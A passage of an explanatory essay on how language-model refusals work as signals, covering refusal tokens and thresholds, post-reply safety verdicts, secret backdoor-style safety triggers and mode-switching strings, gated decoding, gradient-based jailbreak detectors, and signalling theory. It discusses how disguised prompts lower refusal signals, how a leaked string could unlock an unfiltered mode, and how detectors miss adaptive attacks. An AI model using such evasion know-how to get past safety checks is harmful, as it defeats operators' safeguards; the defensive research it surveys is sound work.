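2. The program writes [refuse] if this probability exceeds a threshold T, and [respond] otherwise.
3. The model continues the reply by ordinary decoding.

In D-STT, the program writes the first token regardless of the prompt. Here the program also writes the token, but its choice depends on a probability that the model computes from the prompt. The operator can change the threshold T at any time without retraining. Kainan and Zychlinski note that comparing thresholds takes little compute, because one pass through the model gives the probability without generating full replies.

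### Choosing the threshold

With the payoffs used earlier (1 for answering a benign request and −20 for answering a harmful one), the model should refuse when the chance of harm is above 1/21. Setting T to 1/21 would usually be a mistake, though. P([refuse] | prompt) reflects how often similar prompts had [refuse] in the training data, where refusals are usually much more common than harmful requests are in ordinary use. If the model has learned the training proportions accurately, and harm is the only reason to refuse, the right threshold satisfies

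T ÷ (1 − T) = (1/20) × (odds of [refuse] in training ÷ odds of harm in use).

Jain and colleagues tested their method on CoCoNot, which has 1,000 queries that a model should refuse and 379 that it should answer. If the training data had the same proportions, the odds of [refuse] would be 2.64 to 1. T should then be about 0.93 if 1% of prompts in use are harmful, and about 0.54 if 10% are.

A common score for such tests is F1:

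F1 = 2 × correct refusals ÷ (2 × correct refusals + wrongful refusals + wrongful answers)

A model that refuses every query in CoCoNot gets an F1 of 0.84 (2,000 ÷ 2,379), because almost three-quarters of the queries call for a refusal. An F1 of 0.9 is therefore only about 0.06 better than always refusing.

The refusal rates in the next table are invented. The last column applies them to 10,000 prompts of which 1% are harmful.

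| Threshold T | Refused, of 1,000 to refuse | Refused, of 379 to answer | F1 | Operator's payoff in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 700 (70%) | 8 (2%) | 0.82 | 9,102 |
| 0.5 | 900 (90%) | 38 (10%) | 0.93 | 8,710 |
| 0.1 | 980 (98%) | 152 (40%) | 0.92 | 5,900 |
| 0 | 1,000 (100%) | 379 (100%) | 0.84 | 0 |

A threshold of 0.5 gives the best F1, but 0.9 gives the best payoff. At 0.1 the F1 is almost as good as at 0.5, but the payoff is lower than the 7,900 the operator would get by ignoring the token and answering everything.

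Lowering T from 0.9 to 0.5 adds refusals for 20% of harmful prompts and 8% of benign ones, a likelihood ratio of 2.5. When 1% of prompts are harmful, refusing these extra prompts is worthwhile only if the ratio is at least 4.95, so the operator should not refuse them. The lower threshold would stop 20 more harmful answers, worth 400 points, but refuse 792 more benign users. If 10% of prompts were harmful, a ratio of 0.45 would be enough, and T = 0.5 would be the best threshold in the table.

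The payoffs probably overstate wrongful refusals, because CoCoNot's 379 answerable queries are contrast examples, which resemble queries that a model should refuse. A model would presumably refuse a smaller share of ordinary prompts.

The training data can also include contrast examples. Without them, a word like "kill" might appear only in prompts whose replies begin with [refuse], and the model could learn to react to the word alone. An example such as "How do I kill a frozen program?", paired with a reply that begins with [respond], can train the model to use the rest of the sentence. If such examples cut wrongful refusals from 10% to 5% while correct refusals stayed at 90%, the likelihood ratio of [refuse] would double from 9 to 18.

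### One token or five

CoCoNot covers five reasons for not complying with a request. The request may be unsafe or incomplete, it may need an ability the model lacks, it may have no definite answer, or it may treat the model as human. A single [refuse] token stands for all five. Even if the model used the token perfectly, a reader could tell from it only that a refusal was coming, not whether the request was harmful.

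In the second version, each category has its own refusal token, so the first token can show whether a request is unsafe or incomplete. The operator can also set a different threshold for each category, such as a low one for safety and a high one for incomplete requests, where guessing the user's meaning may do little harm.

The two versions can lead to different decisions even when the total probability of refusal is the same. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.30 to the safety token, 0.25 to the token for incomplete requests, 0.05 to the other three together and 0.40 to [respond]. A single [refuse] token would have a probability of 0.60 and pass a threshold of 0.5, but none of the five separate tokens would. The operator could add up their probabilities to get the same decision as with the single token, or lower the safety threshold to 0.25 so that the safety token alone triggers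 a refusal.

The token the program writes doesn't guarantee what follows. In training, every reply that began with [refuse] went on to decline the request, so a refusal is likely. But the model also uses the prompt to compute each later token. The mathematics model that Chawla and colleagues steered into opening with a refusal sometimes gave the harmful answer anyway. An operator who needs to guarantee a refusal can have the program stop at [refuse] and send a fixed message.

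### Users who try to avoid the token

Jain and colleagues studied how to calibrate a model's refusal rate. They did not test adversaries who rewrite queries to lower the probability of [refuse]. The model computes that probability from the prompt, so the data-processing limit applies, and a harmful user who exactly copies a benign user's prompt gets the same token.

An attacker may not need a very convincing disguise. Suppose a harmful prompt gives [refuse] a probability of 0.99, which is odds of 99 to 1, and the threshold T is 0.93. A disguise that cuts the odds by a factor of ten lowers the probability to 0.91. [refuse] is still far more likely than not, but the program writes [respond] because 0.91 is below T. With T at 0.54, the disguise would have to cut the odds by a factor of more than 80. A lower threshold therefore means an attacker needs a stronger disguise, but it also causes more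 wrongful refusals.

Users may not be able to write the tokens themselves. *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens* (Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the service provider filters out special tokens and can read their probabilities before it sends a reply. Under that assumption, nobody can forge [respond] by typing it, so an attacker has to rely on the wording of the prompt.

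They expect Jain and colleagues' token to perform about as well under attack as ordinary safety training, because it appears only in front of refusals. An attack that makes a compliant reply more likely also makes [refuse] less likely, since a reply can't start with both. For comparison, Xhonneux and colleagues trained a variant in which a warning token comes first and a harmful answer follows. Both can appear in the same reply, so an attacker may obtain the answer without removing the warning. The provider treats the reply as harmful if the warning token's probability exceeds 0.001 or 0.01, depending on the model.

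### A verdict after the reply

The signal can also come at the end of a reply. *STShield* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to finish its reply and then predict one more token, "safe" or "harm". The program sends the reply if the token is "safe" and a fixed refusal if it is "harm", so the result doesn't depend on what the model would write after the verdict. The check adds little delay because the model reuses the computations it made while writing. On ordinary prompts, the average delay rose from 1.73 to 1.75 seconds, compared with 1.78 for Llama Guard, a separate model that checks replies. But the program has to hold back the whole reply until the verdict arrives, so it can't show the reply word by word.

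The training has two parts. In the first, the model sees 1,000 ordinary instructions and learns to give its original answers followed by "safe". The second part uses 100 harmful instructions and a simulated attacker. A language model represents each token of a prompt as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The attacker makes small changes δ to these numbers, in up to eight steps, to minimise

−log P(compliant reply, end marker, "safe" | prompt + δ).

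The attacker therefore tries to obtain both the answer and a false verdict. The model then writes a reply to the altered prompt. The reply is labeled "harm" if it contains no refusal phrase and "safe" if it does. The model trains on the reply and the label together. This attacker can change the numbers freely, whereas a real user can only choose among existing tokens.

Wang, Wang and colleagues also tried each part of the training alone. They used 1,000 hand-written jailbreaks from a collection called DAN, 315 harmful prompts in Bengali and 805 ordinary prompts.

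| Training | DAN jailbreaks that succeeded | Bengali prompts that succeeded | Ordinary prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions only | 4.50% | 6.03% | 89.69% |
| Harmful instructions only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 2.40% | 0.63% | 91.43% |

The first row matches the results without any defence. A model trained only on the verdict "safe" learns to write only that, so its verdict is a pooling signal, the same for harmful and harmless prompts. With harmful instructions alone, the system blocked every prompt, which is equally uninformative. The system distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones only when training combined both kinds of instructions.

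They then tested five automated attacks with 50 harmful instructions. Each cell shows the attack success rate before and after adding STShield. In the first two results columns, any reply without a refusal phrase counts as a success, while in the last, GPT-4 judged the content.

| Attack | Vicuna-13B, by phrases | Llama-2-7B-chat, by phrases | Llama-2-7B-chat, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmpleGCG | 100% → 30% | 100% → 12% | 50% → 0% |
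| AdvPrompter | 100% → 34% | 98% → 0% | 20% → 0% |
| PAIR | 36% → 18% | 18% → 2% | 6% → 0% |
| TAP | 28% → 22% | 18% → 2% | 12% → 2% |
| LLM-Fuzzer | 78% → 28% | 6% → 10% | 22% → 6% |

STShield made a large difference against AmpleGCG and AdvPrompter, which add generated strings to the prompt. The gain against TAP on Vicuna was much smaller, at three prompts out of 50. By the count of refusal phrases, LLM-Fuzzer did slightly better against the defended Llama-2, but GPT-4's ratings suggest that STShield helped there too. The two measures disagree so much because a reply can avoid every refusal phrase and still contain nothing harmful. The training labels also rely on refusal phrases, so a harmful reply that happened to include "Sorry, I cannot" would count as safe.

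The five attacks try to get a compliant answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues don't describe a test in which the attacker also searched for wording that produces a "safe" verdict, although their training simulates such an attack. The prompt is still in the model's context when it generates the verdict, so a user can influence the verdict through the prompt, or by asking for an answer in a form that the model doesn't recognise as harmful. Having the model write "safe" within the reply doesn't forge the verdict, because the program reads only the token after the end marker.

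Unlike [refuse], the verdict can be based on the finished reply. A disguise may hide what a request will lead to, but a useful answer has to contain the instructions. The text of the reply therefore provides evidence of whether it contains dangerous material, but the data-processing limit still applies to judging what the user intends.

STShield lowered general performance a little. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of 10, Vicuna's score fell from 6.54 to 6.24 and Llama-2's from 6.26 to 6.08.

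### A learned prefix

*You Only Need One Single Token to Refine Safety Alignment* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Single Token Alignment, which also trains one token but uses the same token for every request. The method is a form of prompt tuning, in which a developer leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains only a small "soft prompt" that steers the model (*Patching LLM like Software*, 2025). A soft prompt consists of embeddings and needn't correspond to any word. In Single Token Alignment, it is a single embedding, typically with 4,096 adjustable numbers.

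To reduce refusals of benign requests that look harmful, training adjusts the embedding so that the model better distinguishes harmful examples from benign ones. Yu and colleagues filter the data strictly to remove misleading examples, and give more weight to difficult ones through a "focal" mechanism. In the usual form of focal weighting, an example's weight is (1 − p)², where p is the probability the model assigns to the right answer. An example with p = 0.5 therefore counts 25 times as much as one with p = 0.9. Across nine models and ten datasets, Yu and colleagues report a better balance between safety and helpfulness than existing methods.

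Like the forced token in Gu and colleagues' D-STT, the prefix doesn't depend on the request, so any improvement has to show up in the later tokens of the reply. Only the operator can write the prefix. Its embedding matches no word, so a user normally can't reproduce it by sending text, but the user can still change the prompt that follows it.

D-STT's token gets its influence from a habit that safety training has already created, while Yu and colleagues search for the embedding that works best. The [refuse] token differs from both because whether it appears depends on the prompt.

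### Secret triggers

An operator can also train a model to respond to a string that users don't know. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment*, developed such a string to defend against harmful fine-tuning. Some companies let customers train a model further on their own examples, and a customer can use this to remove the model's safety training. In their test, training Llama-2-7B-chat on 100 harmful examples raised the share of harmful questions it answered from 3.27% to 94.91%.

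Their defence borrows from backdoor attacks, in which someone plants a hidden trigger in a model's training data. The provider adds 11 harmful questions answered with refusals to the customer's data. Each begins with the same string of 150 random tokens, which the customer never sees. The customer's harmful examples don't have the string, so the model learns to associate it with refusing. Once the model is in use, the provider puts the string in front of every request, harmful or not.

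Wang, Li and colleagues varied the two steps separately:

| Safety examples added to the customer's data | Harmful questions answered, no string in use | Harmful questions answered, string in use |
|---|---|---|
| 11 examples without the string | 34.91% | 33.09% |
| 11 examples with the string | 26.18% | 3.64% |

The random tokens had almost no effect on a model that hadn't been trained with them, so their influence comes from the association learned in training. The method worked less well on GPT-3.5-Turbo, where the share of requests answered fell from 60% with ordinary safety examples to 14.91%. The method did little further damage to Llama-2's usefulness, with an MT-Bench score of 6.25 compared with 6.32 after fine-tuning with the ordinary safety examples.

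Keeping the string secret protects the association, because a customer who knew it could put it in front of harmful examples and train the model to ignore it. Wang, Li and colleagues therefore rejected easily guessed sentences such as "You are a helpful assistant". Random tokens also worked slightly better than meaningful text. With the standard Llama-2 system prompt as the trigger, the model answered 7.64% of the harmful questions. None of these tests used disguised prompts, so they don't show how well the string would work against a jailbreak.

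### Proof of the writer, evidence about the request

A secret string can be overwhelming evidence about who wrote it. Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. If the operator draws 150 of them at random, a user's chance of guessing the whole string is 1 in 32,000¹⁵⁰, or about 1 in 10⁶⁷⁶. Unless the string has leaked,

P(string | operator wrote it) ÷ P(string | user wrote it) ≈ 10⁶⁷⁶.

For the request that follows, the ratio is

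P(string | harmful request) ÷ P(string | benign request) = 1 ÷ 1 = 1,

because the operator adds the string to every request. A longer secret would increase the first ratio and leave the second unchanged.

The operator can make a secret token informative by using it selectively. In *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training*, Si, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on three kinds of reply to each safety-related prompt: a constructive and safe one, an unfiltered one and a refusal. They paired each kind with a different random string of eight letters and digits in the system prompt, so that the string would switch the model's behaviour. The server adds one of the strings without showing it to the user. Si and colleagues suggest that a moderation system could choose the refusal string whenever it classifies a prompt as high-risk.

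Across five English test sets, the refusal string produced refusals 88.6% of the time. The other 11.4% of replies were safe answers, and some of the prompts were harmless. Like [refuse], the string makes a refusal likely but doesn't guarantee one.

Secrecy matters more here because one of the strings unlocks the unfiltered mode, which is meant for the developer's own safety testing. With that string, the model gave unsafe replies 67.8% of the time. Eight random letters and digits allow about 2.8 trillion combinations, so a leak is a bigger danger than a guess. Si and colleagues also gave another model from the same project random strings instead of the real ones. Its average English safety score fell from 97.45 to 90.83 out of 100, still well above the original Qwen's 78.29, so the wrong strings didn't unlock the unfiltered mode.

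The information in the refusal string comes entirely from the moderation system. If attackers disguise their prompts so well that the system flags harmful and benign ones equally often, the string becomes as uninformative as the filter's alarm in the earlier example. Attackers can do this without learning or writing the string, and its presence still proves that the operator's server inserted it.

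## Reading the opening before deciding: gated decoding

Refusal-gated decoding also treats a refusal opening as evidence. The program lets the model begin a reply, then checks the opening before deciding what to send. Howard and colleagues designed it because models refuse less reliably when the operator makes their sampling more random, a problem that doesn't involve disguised prompts.

The operator sets the randomness with a temperature, T. The program divides every token's score by T before applying softmax, which makes each token's new probability proportional to P(token | prompt)^(1/T). At T = 2, that is the square root of the original probability. If "I" has a probability of 99% and "Sure" has 1%, the square roots are 0.995 and 0.1. Rescaled to sum to 1, they give "Sure" a 9% chance. High temperatures are useful for varied writing, but they make rare compliant openings much more common.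 Temperature doesn't affect greedy decoding, because the most probable token stays the same.

### A trial opening

For each prompt, the program follows these steps:

1. The model writes up to three tokens greedily. After each one, the program compares the text with a list of known refusal openings. The text passes if it could still become one of them or already begins with one.
2. If the text fails, the program erases it and samples a reply from the original prompt at the chosen temperature.
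3. If the text passes all three checks, the model continues greedily. The user receives this reply unless it stops matching the list, in which case the program erases it and samples instead.

Suppose a user asks Qwen2.5-7B how to make a bomb, and the model writes "I", "'m" and "sorry". All three tokens pass, so the model completes the refusal and the user receives it. Three tokens are often enough because the model's refusals are worded so similarly. On one set of harmful prompts, 87 of its 91 greedy refusals began "I'm sorry, but I".

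Suppose the user asks for a bread recipe and the model writes "Here". No refusal on the list begins with that word, so the program erases it and samples a new reply. An opening such as "I would" fails at its second token if no listed refusal begins with those words.

The new reply has the same distribution as it would without the gate. Greedy decoding involves no chance, so the decision to sample depends only on the prompt, and the erased tokens are no longer there to influence later ones. For every prompt that the gate releases,

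P(reply | prompt, released) = P_T(reply | prompt),

where P_T is ordinary sampling at temperature T. If the program had kept "Here", every reply to that prompt would have started with it. D-STT does keep its token, which is how it influences the rest of the reply. In refusal-gated decoding, the trial opening only determines which of two replies the user gets.

The list combines common refusal phrases with others learned for each model. Howard and colleagues had each model answer 1,000 training prompts, used a classifier to label the refusals, and added an opening to the list only if at least 98% of the replies that started with it were refusals.

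### What the gate preserves

Howard and colleagues tested seven models with up to 27 billion parameters on 2,650 prompts from JailbreakBench, XSTest and WildJailbreak, of which a model should refuse 1,300 and answer 1,350. They sampled ten replies to each prompt at each of three temperatures, and three classifiers voted on whether each reply was a refusal. The vote matched the majority of three human readers on 45 of 50 replies.

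At T = 2, ordinary sampling preserved an average of 91.9% of the refusals that the models gave under greedy decoding, and the gate raised this to 98.3%. For prompts that the models didn't refuse, the gate increased the median response time by 2.2% to 4.3%, whereas writing a full greedy reply first nearly doubled it. At least 98.1% of these prompts still received ordinary sampling.

The gate helps more against a user who keeps resubmitting the same prompt. With ordinary sampling, Gemma-4-E4B gave at least one coherent non-refusal in ten tries on 38% of the prompts it refused under greedy decoding. The gate cut this to 6%, because a prompt that passes the test gets the same greedy refusal each time.

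Most of the remaining failures came from refusals with unusual openings. The gate missed 20% of Qwen2.5's greedy refusals, but the model refused again in about four-fifths of the resulting samples, so it lost only 4.3% of its refusals. Across the seven models, 37% of the missed refusals began by deflecting the request and 26% by objecting to it. Only 4% began by complying and declined later.

A preserved refusal isn't necessarily a correct one. The greedy results show how well refusals distinguish harmful prompts from benign ones. This table counts every benign prompt without an answer as refused:

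| Model | WildJailbreak, harmful refused | WildJailbreak, benign refused | Likelihood ratio | JailbreakBench, harmful refused | JailbreakBench, benign refused | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.7% | 5.8% | 12.7 | 92% | 11% | 8.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.5% | 9.2% | 9.4 | 97% | 31% | 3.1 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 85.0% | 11.7% | 7.3 | 95% | 29% | 3.3 |

The ratios are lower on JailbreakBench because it pairs each harmful prompt with a similar benign one. There, Qwen3.5 and Gemma fall below the ratio of 4.95 that would justify a refusal if 1% of prompts were harmful.

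High temperatures sometimes turn an unnecessary refusal into an answer, and the gate prevents this too. On JailbreakBench at T = 2, the gate raised Gemma's refusals of harmful prompts from 94.1% to 96.8% but cut its answers to benign ones from 76.6% to 68.5%. The gain of 2.7 points is only 0.33 times the loss of 8.1, a trade that would not be worthwhile even if 10% of prompts were harmful. Howard and colleagues deliberately let the model's developer choose what it should refuse, and try only to stop the temperature from changing that choice.

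### Reading the model before it writes

A variant can often make the decision before the model writes anything. When the model has read the last token of the prompt, its internal state at a given layer is a list of numbers, h. A small classifier turns this into an estimate of the chance that the greedy reply would be a refusal:

s = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where training sets the weights w and the constant b. If s is very high, the program returns the greedy reply even if its wording isn't on the list. If s is very low, the program samples straight away. In between, it uses the trial opening.

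For Qwen2.5, the cut-offs were 0.97 and 0.21. On 500 prompts held back for calibration, the lower cut-off sent 271 directly to sampling, and the model would have refused only one of them. The variant added at most 0.5% to the median response time, but for six of the seven models that figure excludes the time needed to read the internal state. For Llama, which was measured with that time included, the increase was 0.2%.

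The classifier works because a model's tendency to refuse can be detected before the words of the refusal can. On all seven models, the classifier ranked a random refusal above a random non-refusal more than 99% of the time. Yet when Howard and colleagues converted Qwen2.5's intermediate states into word predictions, "sorry" became the top prediction only at the 22nd or 23rd of its 28 layers.

### "Sure" and "Sorry" as test words

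*Gradient-Controlled Decoding* (Chiniya, Scaria and Chaturvedi, 2026) combines a test with a forced opening. The test measures how the model's weights would have to change to make a particular reply more likely, and it doesn't depend on what the model would write.

The program pairs the prompt with the reply "Sure" and computes the loss, −log P("Sure" | prompt). The gradient of this loss is a list of numbers, one for each weight, showing how the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. An earlier method, GradSafe, had found that harmful prompts paired with "Sure" produce similar gradients. The new method adds "Sorry" and works as follows:

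1. In advance, the operator computes gradients for ten harmful and ten harmless example prompts, and keeps the parts of the model where they differ most clearly.
2. For a new prompt, the program computes one gradient for "Sure" and another for "Sorry". It compares each with the corresponding gradient from the harmful examples, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.
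3. If both similarities exceed their thresholds, the program starts the reply with one or two tokens of a refusal such as "Sorry, I can't", and the model continues. Otherwise, decoding proceeds as usual.

Unlike D-STT's, this forced opening is informative because it appears only after a positive test, though it can be no more informative than the test itself. Like the [refuse] token, it doesn't guarantee what the rest of the reply will say.

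Chiniya and colleagues compared the method with GradSafe on three test sets. Their false-positive figures are consistent with the reported precision and recall only if they are shares of all prompts, so the table shows them recalculated as shares of benign prompts.

| Test set | Harmful flagged, GradSafe | Harmful flagged, new method | Benign flagged, GradSafe | Benign flagged, new method | Likelihood ratio, GradSafe | Likelihood ratio, new method |
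|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 66.4% | 72.7% | 1.7% | 2.7% | 40 | 27 |
| XSTest-v2 | 95.0% | 91.0% | 12.8% | 6.0% | 7.4 | 15 |
| AdvBench | 99.2% | 99.8% | no benign prompts | no benign prompts | – | – |

The main result, a 52% reduction in false positives, applies only to XSTest, where the new method also missed more harmful prompts (9% instead of 5%). On ToxicChat it caught more harmful prompts but flagged about 129 benign ones instead of 79. Requiring a second match can't flag more prompts if the first test stays the same, so the increase must come from different thresholds or scores. AdvBench contains only harmful prompts, so a program that flagged everything would get a perfect score on it.

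If 1% of prompts were harmful, a flag would raise the chance that a prompt is harmful to about 21% at the ToxicChat ratio and 13% at the XSTest ratio. Both are high enough to justify a refusal. But the best thresholds differed between the two test sets, and an operator whose users write differently might not get these results.

Some errors suggest the test responds to topics and alarming words. It correctly flagged a request for help whittling a knife to kill someone, but it also flagged "How do I whittle a knife?" and a question about how the US tax authority handles fraud. Chiniya and colleagues propose adding similar harmless questions to the examples. They also cite an experiment in which the number of harmless examples made almost no difference to GradSafe's accuracy, so their proposal would help only if the kind of example matters more than the number.

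### When the prompt is disguised

Howard and colleagues used only undisguised WildJailbreak prompts, and they state that their method adds no protection when a harmful prompt already gets an answer under greedy decoding. If a disguise changes the greedy opening from "I'm sorry" to "Sure", the gate releases the prompt at the first token. The reply then has the same distribution as it would without the gate, as replies to ordinary prompts do.

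Reading the internal state doesn't solve this problem if the classifier has learned to predict refusals, because even a perfect classifier would predict that the model is about to comply. A classifier trained to detect harm might do better. *HARC* (2026) finds that Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B represent harmfulness and refusal separately in some layers, and suggests that certain disguises suppress the refusal signal whether or not the harm signal is present.

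Chiniya and colleagues call their AdvBench result robust under adaptive attack, but they report no experiment in which an attacker adapts to the method, and they list such attacks as a possible weakness. ToxicChat does include some disguised prompts. For *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected 10,166 real prompts from users of a public chatbot and labelled 1.75% of them as jailbreaks. At that rate, about 89 of the 5,083 prompts in this test would be jailbreaks, but Chiniya and colleagues don't report results for them separately. An overall detection rate can hide poor results on jailbreaks. One classifier that Lin and colleagues trained on older data caught 37% of toxic prompts but only 5% of jailbreaks.

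There is more evidence on GradSafe, which uses "Sure" alone. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with nine kinds of attack. On average, 64% of the disguised prompts got past it, and the attack success rate fell only from 23.7% to 22.4%. *SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on the same model with six of those kinds. There, 63% got past it, and the success rate fell only from 9.98% to 9.80%.

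GradSafe blocked more than a third of the prompts but prevented few successful attacks, because it mostly blocked prompts that the model would have refused anyway. In Zhang, Hu and colleagues' test, it blocked 58% of the prompts from an attack that splits a request into less suspicious parts, yet that attack's success rate remained 10%. If GradSafe had blocked successful and unsuccessful prompts equally often within each kind of attack, the average success rate would have fallen to about 7.6%. A test that relies on the same reactions as the model's refusals can therefore miss the same attacks that the model fails to refuse. Adding "Sorry" might help, but neither comparison tested it.

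The same model can reveal much more when the program asks it a different question. SelfGrader, Zhang, Hu and colleagues' own method, asks the model to grade how malicious a prompt is from 0 to 100. Instead of taking the grade the model would write, it reads the probabilities of the number tokens and calculates their average. It then does the same for how benign the prompt is, and combines the two averages:

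score = ½ × malicious grade + ½ × (100 − benign grade).

The program blocks the prompt if the score is above 50. It let through only 2.5% of the disguised prompts and wrongly blocked 1.9% of benign ones, for a likelihood ratio of about 51. The instructions include graded examples, and 70% of the disguised prompts passed without them. With suitable examples, Llama-3 could therefore recognise most of these requests as harmful, including many that GradSafe let through.

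The grade still depends on the prompt, so a user can try to lower it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested an attack that searches for text to add to a prompt so that the grader allows the request, and none of the resulting prompts passed. But they ran this test on their own defence, and Nasr and colleagues' results suggest that such tests can miss stronger attacks.

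## What would make the signal costly to fake

Harmful users can pool with benign ones when rewriting a prompt has no drawbacks, but in practice it often has some. A harmful user may have to spend time finding a disguise that works, accept a worse answer or risk losing an account. Economists worked out in the 1970s how such drawbacks can keep a signal reliable, using the job market as their main example.

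### Spence's education model

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Spence considered an employer who can see how much education an applicant has but not how productive the applicant will be. The University of Ferrara's *Spence's Job Market Signaling Model* gives his numbers. Type I workers produce 1 and type II workers produce 2. An amount y of education costs a type I worker y and a type II worker y/2, perhaps because type II workers learn faster. Education doesn't make anyone more productive in this example. The employer pays 2 to applicants with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else.

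More education than y* brings no extra pay, and neither does any amount below it, so each worker chooses between 0 and y*:

| Worker | Pay minus cost with no education | Pay minus cost with y* |
|---|---|---|
| Type I | 1 | 2 − y* |
| Type II | 1 | 2 − y*/2 |

Type I workers skip education if y* is above 1, and type II workers get it if y* is below 2, so any requirement between 1 and 2 separates the types. At y* = 1.2, a type I worker would net 0.8 by meeting the requirement, less than the 1 they get without education, while a type II worker would net 1.4. The employer's rule is then correct, because everyone who meets the requirement produces 2. Both types would meet a requirement of 0.8 and neither would meet one of 2.5, so both requirements would lead to pooling.

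Separation can leave everyone worse off. If 30% of workers are type I and nobody can signal, competing employers pay everyone the average product of 1.7. With y* = 1.2, type I workers get 1 and type II workers get 1.4, although the workforce produces as much as before. In his MIT lecture notes, the economist David Autor draws from Spence the lesson that people may gain privately from disclosing information that has zero or negative social value. Refusals differ in that identifying harmful users prevents harm, which may justify some burden on benign ones.

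### Single crossing

Each extra unit of education costs a type I worker 1 and a type II worker 0.5. This satisfies a condition economists call single crossing, which requires each extra unit of the signal to cost more for the types who shouldn't send it than for those who should. The name comes from a graph of pay against education, where each line connects the combinations that a worker finds equally good. The lines have a slope of 1 for type I and 0.5 for type II, so a line for one type crosses a line for the other only once.

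Signals can take forms other than education. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001) gives the example of managers who signal high profits by paying dividends despite the extra tax.

For refusals, let v be the value of an answer to a user and c the cost of the signal that obtains it. Separation requires

c(benign) < v(benign) and c(harmful) > v(harmful).

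A free signal always fails the second condition, because a harmful user wants the answer. This rules out a phrase such as "for research purposes", which anyone can type. A cost that is the same for everyone doesn't help either if benign and harmful users both value the answer at 1. Everyone would send the signal at a cost of 0.5, and no one would at 1.5. If harmful users instead value the answer at 3, a cost of 2 deters only the benign users.

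Users don't pay for the first token of a reply, but they may have to pay to change it. The cost of an opening such as "Sure" is therefore

c(type) = the lowest cost, for that type, of a prompt that draws the opening and still gets a useful answer.

A benign user who asks plainly and gets an answer needs no extra effort, while a harmful user needs as much as the easiest disguise that works. A natural opening, or a trained token such as [refuse], can therefore meet the single-crossing condition only if disguise is hard. The forced token in D-STT can't meet it at all, because it appears for every prompt without any effort from the user.

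### Reading an unexpected signal

Costs also help a receiver interpret a message that nobody was expected to send, when Bayes' rule doesn't determine what the receiver should believe. In 1987 In-Koo Cho and David Kreps proposed a test for such cases, the intuitive criterion, which Zeng divides into two steps. The first step is to find the types of sender that could gain from the message if the receiver responded as favourably as possible. The second is to assume that the message came from one of those types. If one of them would then be sure to gain by sending it, the proposed equilibrium fails.

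In Spence's example, suppose 30% of workers are type I, nobody gets any education and everyone is paid 1.7. Then an applicant appears with 0.4 units of education. A type I worker could get at most 2 − 0.4 = 1.6 by doing this, less than 1.7, but a type II worker could get 2 − 0.2 = 1.8. The employer should therefore conclude that the applicant is type II and pay 2. Other type II workers would then do the same, and the pooling equilibrium would break down. The criterion also rules out education requirements higher than needed to separate the types, so the only equilibrium left is the one where type II workers get y* = 1 units of education and type I workers get none.

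Joseph Stiglitz objected that this reasoning undermines itself. If all type II workers got 0.4 units of education, employers would pay applicants without education only 1. Type I workers would then do better by getting 0.4 units too. With both types educated, pay would return to 1.7, and the type II workers would have spent 0.2 without raising their pay. Zeng's alternative criterion keeps the pooling equilibrium in this example when no more than half the workers are type I.

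When messages are free, the intuitive criterion has no effect. Suppose a model refuses everyone and a user tries a new phrase. Both benign and harmful users would gain from an answer, so the criterion's first step rules out neither type. The model can still treat the phrase as a sign of a harmful user.

### When lies cost something

Navin Kartik's 2009 model of lying costs falls between cheap talk and Spence's model. The sender makes a claim about the state, which costs more the further it is from the truth. The cost might come from fabricating evidence, the risk of a penalty or a dislike of lying.

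A simplified version uses the adviser from the cheap-talk game, who sees t and wants a decision of t + b. Here t can be any number, and the adviser reports a number m. The adviser's payoff is

−(y − t − b)² − k(m − t)²,

where k sets the cost of lying. If the adviser always exaggerates by an amount a, the decision-maker can subtract it and pick y = m − a. The adviser's best report satisfies

b − (m − a − t) = k(m − t).

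Substituting m = t + a gives a = b/k. With b = 0.1 and k = 1, an adviser who sees 0.3 reports 0.4, and the decision-maker subtracts 0.1 and picks 0.3. Every report is too high by 0.1, so the decision-maker can always recover the truth. The adviser gains nothing from exaggerating, but an honest report of 0.3 would lead to a decision of 0.2, even further from the 0.4 that the adviser wants.

The adviser exaggerates more when the penalty for lying is smaller. At k = 0.1, the adviser exaggerates by 1 instead of 0.1. In Kartik's own model, the state and the claims have an upper limit, so senders in the higher states run out of room to exaggerate and all make the highest claim. That claim doesn't reveal which of those states the sender is in, though lower claims are still informative despite being inflated.

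Users who explain why they need an answer may face the same pressure. If some attackers falsely write that a client has authorised a security test, an honest tester may have to add the dates and scope of the contract to seem credible. But dates are easy to invent too, so almost anyone can tell the most detailed story. If the model can't check the story, the situation is close to the case where k is zero.

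### A published rule and people who adapt

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) studies a decision-maker who commits to a rule before people respond, as an operator does with a fixed model. The decision-maker, called Jury, publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and each person can then change the features the rule uses, at some cost. Acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so a person who would be rejected will make a change that gets them accepted if it costs less than 2.

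Their opening example is the number of books in a child's home, which predicts success at school. If a school used it for admissions, parents could buy books. Suppose the school wants children from homes with at least 50 books, admission is worth 2 to parents, and each book costs them 0.05. Parents will buy up to 39 books, because 40 would cost as much as admission is worth. A requirement of 50 books would then admit children from any home that started with 11 or more. A requirement of 89 admits exactly the children the school wanted, because a home that started with 50 can reach it by buying 39, while a home that started with 49 would have to buy 40.

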